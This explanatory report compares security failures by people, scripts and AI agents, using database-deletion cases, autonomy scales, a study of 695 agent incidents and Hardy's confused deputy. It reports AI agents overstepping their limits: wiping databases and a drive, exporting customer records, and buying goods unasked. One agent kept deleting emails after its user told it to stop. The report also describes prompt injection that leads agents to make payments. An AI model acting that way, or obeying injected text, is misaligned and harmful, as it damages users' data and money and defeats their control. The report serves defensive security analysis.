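# How security failures differ when people, automated software or AI agents make the decisions

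## Three kinds of operator and the terms for comparing them

Computer security concerns actions on systems, such as reading a file, changing a record, paying an invoice or deleting a table. For most of the history of computing, people either took these actions directly or wrote rules for a program to follow. In the mid-2020s, it also became common to give an AI agent a goal in ordinary language and let it work out the actions for itself. In this report, an *operator* is any person, program or AI agent that chooses and carries out an action on a system.

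Wiping a database destroys the same data whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent does it, but how the deletion comes about differs, and so do the precautions that would have prevented it.

### One task, three operators

All three kinds of operator clear out test databases. Software teams commonly keep two databases with the same structure. The live one, which engineers call "production", holds customers' records. The test one holds disposable data, and the team empties it whenever a test needs a clean start. The command to empty either database may be the same except for the address, a line of text that gives the server's location and usually a password. If an operator uses the production address by mistake, the command deletes the customers' records.

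A human operator interprets instructions using whatever else they know about the company. They can access whatever their accounts permit, which may be far more than the day's task needs. *Incident report for February 21st, 2024* (Kinoshita, 2024) describes how someone building a feature at Resend, an email-sending service, ran a migration, a command that alters a database's structure, on their own machine. The command ran against the production database and deleted every table in it. Staff noticed about a minute later, but they picked the wrong backup timestamp, spent six hours on a restoration that failed, and had the service running again only after about twelve hours.

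Conventional software runs code, a set of rules that programmers write in advance, and it treats the same input in the same state the same way. It can act on whatever its configuration and credentials let it reach. The code-hosting company GitHub had a test routine that destroyed and re-created its test database before every run, so that each run began from a known state. In November 2010, according to GitHub's *Today’s Outage*, an engineer was upgrading the test setup when a configuration error aimed the routine at the live database. The routine followed its rules and destroyed and re-created that database instead.

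A program raises an alarm only for conditions that its developers foresaw, so people are usually the ones who notice a problem. Linear (2024), which makes project-tracking software, described a migration that deleted several live database tables without triggering the company's monitors. Around 30 minutes after the migration, an engineer saw something odd in their own notification inbox, and users were also reporting trouble.

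An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) concerns an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that was repairing the database structure of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the developer had also allowed it to study the code, run commands and fix problems unaided. The agent ran a comparison command from Prisma, a tool for managing databases. That command needs a disposable "shadow" database to work in, but the agent gave it the live database's address, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables.

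In this case the agent itself reported the failure. Some minutes later, after a series of routine progress messages, it said that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, and a single case is weak evidence that agents generally report their mistakes.

### How an AI agent works

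An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on text that produces more text and cannot delete anything by itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries jointly wrote, lists what surrounds the model: external tools, data sources, memory, planning workflows, and the privileges that let the system act on other systems.

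Text turns into action through a loop, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets out in a few steps:

1. The model reads its context, meaning all the text currently in front of it: the request, its standing instructions and the results so far.
2. It produces a tool call, a structured line of text that names an operation and its parameters.
3. An execution layer, which is ordinary software, carries out the call.
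4. The result joins the context, and the model reads again.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) illustrates the loop with a small request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The software around the model first collects descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, along with remembered facts such as the user's location. The agent then fetches the forecast, writes it to a file in a suitable format and reports back. Similarly, if asked to empty the test database, the agent might list the project's files, open a settings file, find two addresses in it, pick one, run a command and read the output, although none of these steps were in the request.

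The tool calls need credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes how, in practice, an agent inherits whatever credentials are in the developer's working environment, such as a server login key, an access token for the code repository or a profile for the cloud account. Many of these give access to much more than the task requires. The settings file that the agent opens to find the test database may well contain the password to the live database.

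An AI agent may respond to the same request with different actions on different days, for two reasons. First, a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and most products choose among them with some randomness, so two runs can diverge at any step. Second, the context varies, even if developers fix the random draws. A renamed file, a new error message or a leftover comment in the code changes what the model reads, and so may change what it does next. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, trace many of the security problems of agents to the fact that nobody has fully specified their behaviour in advance.

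Research on "software agents" long predates language models, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the older kind chose among actions its designers had defined. Present-day cloud services are similarly constrained, since one component calls another through a fixed interface, with a credential that covers particular operations. In an AI agent, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), the model decides which tools to call and which data to fetch based on the content of its context. A successful test is therefore good evidence of how a script will behave on its next run under the same conditions, but weaker evidence for an agent, whose behavior can vary between runs. People's behavior varies too, so in this respect an agent is more like an employee than a script. However, the variation is in what the model requests. The execution layer that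 handles those requests is still conventional software, and its developers can write it to refuse them.

### Accidents and attacks

A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not an attacker caused it. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone who should not have it, integrity is lost when someone or something wrongly alters data, and availability is lost when people entitled to use a system or its data cannot do so. Resend, GitHub and the developer with the personal website all suffered security failures, though nobody attacked them.

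This is a mainstream definition. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security cases from around the world, counts any event that compromises one of the three properties as an incident. Its classification covers both criminal gangs and an employee who leaves documents in an aircraft seat pocket. Under European data protection rules, a breach can likewise be "accidental or unlawful", according to the European Data Protection Board's page *Personal data breaches*.

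An older tradition defined security failures more narrowly. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and described each as the work of an unauthorised person or an intruder. Its definition of protection excluded features that could only prevent mistakes. The paper argued that a system could have many such features and still offer no security against someone determined to get in.

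That warning still holds, because an "Are you sure?" prompt may catch a tired engineer's mistake but will not delay an attacker. The argument for treating accidents and attacks together is that many of them depend on the same excessive permissions. An agent with the password to a live database can wipe it because it confused two addresses, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a document that the agent read (prompt injection). Taking the password away prevents both. Ibrahim and Li reach the same conclusion about agents in general. They find that stolen privileges, prompt injection and misoperation share a common failure, which is that nobody had limited the privileges tightly enough.

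The share of security failures caused by accidents is harder to establish. In Verizon's figures, "miscellaneous errors" made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Over the same editions, the share of "system intrusion" rose from 36% to 61%, so the number of errors may not have fallen. Verizon also counts only confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party as a breach, so these percentages exclude incidents such as a company deleting its own database.

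### Least privilege, separation of duties and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that no one knew how to build a flawless system, and offered eight design principles to reduce the number and seriousness of the flaws. Three of these principles apply directly to the choice of operator.

*Least privilege* is the rule that an operator should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to "every program and every user", and said its main benefit was to limit the damage from an accident or error. An operator that clears a test database, for example, doesn't need permission to delete anything from the live one. Both companies drew this lesson afterwards. Resend resolved that no user role its staff could access should have write privileges on the production database, and GitHub planned to make its live machines unreachable from the test machine. These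 measures protect live data even if nobody notices the mistake.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent, because the minimum permissions for a job depend on its steps, which the agent chooses as it goes. Ibrahim and Li think it is infeasible to list every allowed operation and would instead limit the resources an agent can reach. That is easy for the database chore, where the agent can be given access to the test database without the live one, but a request to "fix whatever is slowing the site down" has no such obvious boundary.

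*Separation of duties* is the rule that a sensitive action needs two independent parties. Saltzer and Schroeder described a slightly wider idea, "separation of privilege", which covers any lock with two keys, such as a bank safe-deposit box. Once different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. If Resend's production database had required a second engineer's consent before dropping tables, someone would have had to look at the mistaken command before it ran. The protection depends on the parties being independent, so a developer who lets an agent both issue a deletion and confirm it loses that protection.

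*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed in the meantime. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern scenario in which a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and the system does not check again. An attacker who later takes over one component can then use the old approval to reach account-management functions.

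Complete mediation enforces whatever permissions exist, including unwise ones. The Opus 5 agent held valid credentials for the live database, so a check at every access would have allowed it to delete all 22 tables. Smith (2012) judged in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security work, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Agents are a new reason to revive complete mediation, because they choose most of their actions after any check at start-up.

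### Mixed systems

Real systems combine the three operators, and the Opus 5 case contains all of them. The developer granted access, the agent chose the command and filled in the address, and Prisma, a conventional program, deleted the data. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that the tool wipes its shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

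Observers have blamed different parts of the chain. Antipov put much of the blame on the access, which came with no isolation, restricted role or manual confirmation. Madden called such episodes failures of the tool, and presented a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database to misdirect. He had a product to promote, but his point is fair, because people were making the same mistake with the same class of commands before agents arrived. He also conceded that no tool can stop a process that has a database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. A narrower credential, a correct address or a more cautious tool would each have saved this database, and each was a separate decision made by a different party.

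The older cases also involved more than one kind of operator. At Resend, a person chose the command and a migration tool dropped the tables. At GitHub, a person made the configuration error and the test routine acted on it. Sorting whole organisations into human-run, automated and AI-run would therefore explain little, because a company that uses agents still has people who grant access and scripts that carry out commands. It is more useful to compare individual decisions by who or what made them, and when. At GitHub, whoever wrote the test routine decided then that it would destroy a database, and a mistake during a later upgrade determined which one.

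## Where and when the decision is made

The *locus of decision* is who or what chooses an action, and when. At Resend, an engineer made the decision when running the command. At GitHub, the programmer made it when writing the test routine. In the Opus 5 case, the model made it partway through a repair job.

A person usually decides at the moment of acting and can take account of anything they notice. For automated software, a programmer decides in advance for every case the program will meet, including cases the programmer never imagined. An AI agent's model decides at run time, as a person does, but often based on text that nobody reviewed beforehand.

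The timing of a decision determines when someone else can check it. A colleague can read a script before its first run, and their findings hold as long as the code, its settings and its environment stay the same. Nobody can read an agent's command before the model produces it, but people can check the agent's permissions in advance and write software that inspects each command as it appears.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a request such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open, so a person who gives it to an agent also lets the agent decide how to do the work.

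Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how much discretion people hand over in coding. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each user message set off around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

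Choosing a command that deletes data is an execution decision, so a user may decide everything they care about and still leave the model to choose the command that wipes a database. The percentages depend on a model's interpretation of transcripts. They also exclude sessions with no interactive user, which make up a substantial share of the product's use. People presumably decide even less in those sessions.

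### Autonomy, authority and capability

*Autonomy* is how much an operator completes between one point where a person is involved and the next. A backup script that runs unattended for a year has a lot of autonomy, even though a programmer chose its actions in advance. An agent that waits for consent before every command has very little, although its model chooses which command to propose.

*Authority* is permission to act, and on a computer it usually comes with a credential. The password to a live database lets its holder delete the tables, whether a user, a programmer or a model chose the deletion. If an administrator takes the password away from an agent, the model still chooses the agent's actions, but the database will reject any attempt to delete the tables.

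*Capability* is what an operator can do without restrictions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it does large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision.

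Usage data from early 2026 fit this view. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two measures are not directly comparable, since METR's figure is the time a person would need. But the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026 without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as the model.

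If an agent's autonomy depends largely on the software around its model, it should be possible to assess that autonomy by reading the software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact. They would have the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then repeat them with increasing help from a standby user until its results pass a threshold. This test partly undermines their distinction between autonomy and capability, because a better model needs less help and so gets a higher autonomy rating, even if its developers have changed nothing else.

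### Levels of automation

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale in 1978 for controlling undersea machines from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined it into the version that researchers still cite. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the levels, which in simplified form are:

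1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
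9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Some of these levels are familiar security controls. Level 5 is an approval checkpoint, and level 6 is a delay during which someone can cancel a payment or a deletion.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own degree of automation, so a single number for the whole system would hide differences between them. For example, an agent clearing a test database might read the settings and work out which address is which on its own, but need a person's approval before it runs the command.

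The ten levels describe how much is left for the person to do, but not when the choice is made. GitHub's test routine and an unsupervised agent would both rank near the top, although a programmer chose the routine's action in advance and the agent's model chooses its action while the agent is running. Two systems at the same level may therefore need different checks.

Feng and colleagues' scale is specific to AI agents and has five levels, each named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator", which here means only someone who directs the agent.

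| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Directs all the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supplies missing credentials, resolves blockages and approves consequential actions |
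| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, handled at every level with the same model, tools and computer. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3 it drafts a plan, revises it after the user comments, and checks its references with them. At level 5 it finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report.

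They propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that developers renew the certificate when they change the agent's tools or environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter governance at higher levels. The scale needs care in security work because the "user" may be another AI agent. An agent could therefore be at level 2, in constant consultation, without any person taking part.

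### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer downloads a clean-up script, runs it without reading it, and loses a table of customer records. The engineer decided to run the script, but its author decided what it would delete, and did so when writing it. This does not settle who is to blame, because the engineer supplied the permissions, skipped the reading that might have caught the problem, and could have used an account with no access to live data.

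A more common puzzle is a person who approves every command an agent proposes without reading any of them. The locus is with the model, because a person who would have approved anything has not influenced which command the agent ran. This is true even though the arrangement looks like level 5 on the older scale, where the computer acts only with consent. A reviewer who reads the proposals and sometimes refuses one shares in the decision. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" among the open problems at the approver level, along with how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

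Many approvals are real decisions about only part of a change. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for a woman with no formal training in software engineering. She could not realistically review the code, yet every change needed her approval before it went live. She tried out each change in staging, a private copy of the platform, where she could judge whether a page or a scheduling feature did what she wanted, so her approval was a real decision about those features.

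It was much less of one for the parts she could not see, such as backups. Several monitors checked that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. She had also kept production data out of the agents' reach, which protected it whether or not she understood their code. The evidence comes from one platform, and its creator was the main source, but Ferris and Bonilla checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

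An agent may also write a script that runs every night. The model chooses the script's actions once, and from then on the script is conventional software. A person can read the script before its first run, which is impossible with commands that an agent makes up as it goes. If nobody reads it, the model's choices take effect every night without review.

Something like this seems to have happened on the healthcare platform. A monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. Ferris and Bonilla describe the platform's checks as a "fallible software layer". If the monitor was ordinary code, an agent probably chose the repair when it wrote the monitor, and nobody reconsidered that choice each time the repair ran.

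When a timer starts a fresh agent every night, the timetable is fixed, but the model chooses its actions again on each run, using whatever it reads that night. Inspecting Monday's commands therefore gives only limited assurance about Tuesday's. The schedule may look the same as one for a fixed script.

### A study of 695 incidents

The largest comparison of failures at different levels of autonomy is Carnegie Mellon University's *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They looked for records that named any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

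They then excluded 255 records in which the system was not an agent, no failure had occurred, or the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents. To see what the search had missed, they screened 280 of the remaining records and found 23 more that qualified, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, the full collections would contain roughly 230 further cases, about a quarter of the relevant total.

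Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into two autonomy bands. In the low-autonomy band, the user directed the work or took part in it, and was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the high-autonomy band, the agent led while people delegated, approved or observed. The coders classified each incident by the role people actually held when the failure happened, and counted 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

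Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups with the rest of the team over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. An incident can involve several failure modes, so the columns below add up to more than the totals of 453 and 242 incidents.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
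|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear agent role | The user does not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | The user cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
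| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not restore control | 25 | 17 |
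| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the outcome | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | The user comes to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 49 | 5 |

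To check reliability, two of the researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, and divided the other 556 between them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.95 for the autonomy band, and ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. It was 0.85 in an earlier check of 50 decisions about which incidents to include. These scores are high, but the coders had written the definitions themselves, and outsiders might agree less.

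### How the same failure changes form

All 12 failure modes occur at both low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, the harm more often depends on a person believing or using what the system produced, whereas a highly autonomous agent may already have acted on files, money or other people.

Errors can go undetected whether an AI has low or high autonomy. In a low-autonomy case, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department containing invented references, which an academic noticed after publication. In a high-autonomy case, an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and their ordinary code repeated the agent's mistake as they ran. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

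Limited visibility changes in a similar way. The hidden part can be a single action, as when a woman in Portland did not know that Amazon's Alexa had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. In a later case, an attacker reached a trading agent's dashboard and left it deceptive instructions, which nobody saw until the agent had transferred about $106,200 in cryptocurrency.

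Mistakes also become harder to repair. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false result came back three days after it was removed. The company could at least correct that statement in principle. But when an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, it could not restore their place when asked, and that member had no connection with the agent or its user.

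Failures that nobody had time to stop are the most concentrated at high autonomy of the 12 modes, with 54 of 60 incidents in that band. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had gone. The high-autonomy band also includes several database deletions, an outage at Amazon's cloud business after its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions, and an agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop.

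These counts do not measure how often agents fail, because journalists and the public never hear of some failures, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the numbers. Mittal and colleagues analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and surveyed 73 experienced users, and found that neither the posts nor the users' unprompted memories gave a reliable estimate of how common each failure was. The users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice, so a collection of reported incidents may be missing some of the worst ones.

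Calculating a failure rate requires a count of everything agents do, and usage data can provide part of that count. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were labelled irreversible. This suggests that most agent actions can be undone, but the model often had no information about what the customer's systems did next.

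The two bands are also broad. High autonomy includes cases where the user approves a plan before the agent starts and could still prevent the harm, as well as cases where the user sees only a summary after it is too late. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so some of the contrast between the bands may reflect differences between older and newer products.

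The study's main limitation for comparing people, programs and agents is that its low-autonomy band consists mostly of chatbots, with some voice assistants and image generators. The study has no group of conventional programs, such as GitHub's test routine, or of people doing the same work unaided. It can show how failures of AI systems change as people delegate more to them, but it cannot show that agents fail differently from scripts or employees. Many of its cases, such as emotional attachment to a companion chatbot, are not security failures.

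### The deployment and the model

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends more on how an organisation deploys an agent than on which model the agent uses. They point to how much the agent does between the times a person is involved, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Without a way to pay, the same agent could only have returned a list of prices.

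Safety tests of a model typically check whether it follows harmful instructions or resists attacks. But in many of the 695 incidents, the agent misread an ordinary request, with no attacker or harmful instruction involved. A user might have caught the mistake if the product had shown them the intended action first. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tests that keep the model and the task the same, vary the deployment, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

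The study included no such test, so its evidence for the claim comes from comparing different products in different situations. The claim is still convincing about what people can stop and undo, because a better model cannot add a pause button to a product that lacks one. It is less convincing about whether a failure happens at all, because a more careful model might have asked the journalist before buying the eggs, even with his card available.

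The points at which humans are involved can change once an agent is in use, although Wang and colleagues describe them as set at deployment. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The model also affects when humans are involved. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

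Undoing an action depends more on preparation. In one incident, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and it erased a whole drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. To avoid losing them, someone would have had to make a separate backup or block that command before the agent started.

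## Acting with someone else's permission

The Opus 5 agent could empty a live database because its developer had given it access, and the engineer at Resend could do the same because the company had granted access. *Delegated authority* is permission that belongs to one party, the *principal*, but that another operator uses. Organisations depend on it because the owners of the money, records and servers can't do all the work themselves.

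Ibrahim and Li base their account of delegation to agents on contract law, where one party assigns a duty, another performs it, and a third is entitled to the result. Delegation can be conditional. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network.

### One permission, four holders

Suppose a finance manager is allowed to pay suppliers up to $10,000 per invoice and lets an employee make these payments. The company later automates the routine payments with a program that runs under its own account, called a service account. Finally, the company gives an AI agent access to the supplier inbox and the payment system.

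| Holder | What limits the permission | When it ends | Who answers for its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Company policy and the payment system's ceiling | When the manager changes job or leaves | The manager |
| Employee | The same ceiling, the manager's instructions and the employee's own judgement | When the manager withdraws it or the employee leaves | The employee, and the manager as supervisor |
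| Service account | The program's code and the scope of its credential | Often only when someone revokes the credential | The program's owner, and the programmer for its rules |
| AI agent | The scope of its credential and any checks in the software around the model | When the credential expires or someone revokes it | Whoever the company has named, if anyone |

Many of the employee's limits are unwritten. Nobody has to explain that the permission covers only real suppliers and goods that arrived.

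The service account has no such judgement, but its code restricts it in much the same way. The program pays only invoices that someone has marked as approved, although its credential might allow it to pay any invoice. That credential is often an API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended program from anything else that has the key, and organisations revoke such keys by hand and irregularly.

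The agent has no fixed code to restrict its payments, and its judgement is less predictable than the employee's. The instruction "Deal with the supplier inbox" sets a goal but doesn't list the payments the agent may make. Many agents use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The application receives a token with a scope, such as permission to send email, but an ordinary scope doesn't specify who may receive the email or which task it should serve.

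Token expiry times also match the work poorly, since a token can outlast the task by hours or run out halfway through. *Authorization Architectures* uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was appropriate at the start and becomes stale or excessive as the work proceeds. An agent can also gain a serious new power without any change to its code, for example if an administrator approves it to read a calendar and someone later connects it to the payment system.

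### Hardy's confused deputy

Permissions can fail even when every access check works as designed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described such a failure, which had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He called his account "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of statistics on which language features people used, in a directory called SYSX. To let the compiler update that file, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing file.

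One customer learned the billing file's name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The request then passed through these steps:

1. The system let the customer run the compiler, which any customer could do.
2. The compiler accepted the file name, since customers were free to choose where their output went.
3. The compiler asked the operating system to open the billing file for writing.
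4. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
5. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The operating system checked the compiler's permission but not the customer's. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one kind of authority from the customer who ran it and another from its licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A *confused deputy* is an operator that someone induces to use its own permissions for a party who lacks them.

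Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name had not existed when the programmers wrote the code. Protecting the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence, so reading the code alone would not have revealed the fault.

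Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats" to state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would now fail. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and permissions governed more than files. The rules for opening a file were also growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

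### Capabilities and ambient authority

The compiler had *ambient authority*. A program with this kind of authority only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the operation if any of the program's permissions covers it. Windows and Unix normally work this way, since a program runs with the permissions of the user who started it. A coding agent also has ambient authority when a developer starts it in a terminal where their own logins are available.

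Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies one object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The customer would give it a second capability, for the debugging output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability to give, and the compiler could not write to that file just because the customer named it. This is like giving a parking attendant the key to one car, rather than letting the attendant keep every key and saying which car to fetch.

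This removes the fault because the permission comes with the request. Under ambient authority, the customer supplied the name, the compiler supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them.

Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, so he had a commercial interest in favoring capabilities. He reported that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with lists of who may access what. He also warned that adding capabilities on top of traditional permissions sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. This warning is relevant to agents because companies mostly add them to existing accounts and permission systems.

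### What an AI agent adds

An agent may hold a company's credentials, act for a particular user and read text from strangers, all within one context. *Authorization Architectures* describes how this can produce a confused deputy. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a prompt injection requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment system makes the payment. Like Tymshare's operating system, the payment system checks the caller but not whose request is being carried out.

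The compiler had a specific place for the customer's file name, and its programmers knew that anything there came from the customer. The agent instead receives the user's request and the stranger's message as text in the same context, and a model decides what to do about both. The authority is also spread across the user, the company and two agents, so the condition that the job was read-only can be lost at any handover.

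Capabilities protect an AI agent less completely than they protect Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures* argues that the confused deputy cannot arise if components can use only the references they hold. That works for the compiler because its code always uses one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. But an agent that legitimately holds capabilities for both the inbox and the payment system chooses between them at run time, and text in the inbox may influence the choice. It would be safer to split the job so that the agent that reads strangers' messages has no payment capability and cannot pass a payment request to an agent that does. The review found no framework for agents that enforced capability discipline from the user through to the final tool.

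Agents can also learn things from a combination of permissions that no single permission would reveal. An AI personal assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources disclosed. A human assistant could do this too, but combining information from many sources is one of the main things people want agents to do. Checking each tool separately would not prevent such inferences.

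### Attenuation

*Attenuation* is the rule that each handover may narrow a permission but never widen it. An inbox agent that can read all invoices and prepare payments might ask a helper agent to extract the total from one invoice. The helper should receive permission only to read that invoice. It then cannot make a payment, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so.

One way to implement the rule is with a macaroon, a credential that its holder can restrict further before passing it on. The inbox agent could limit the helper's credential to one task, one service, a few uses or the next ten minutes. The service that receives the credential enforces these restrictions, so it has to be able to interpret them.

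Ibrahim and Li propose instead that the system check the whole chain of delegation at every request. In their example, a user, Bob, lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department's area, which contains a folder Bob may view. The system identifies the set of agents that have received authority from someone who may view the folder, and the set of agents with an active session in the right area. An agent may open the folder only if it is in both sets. When the hour ends, or an administrator removes the session from that area, the agent drops out of one set and immediately loses access.

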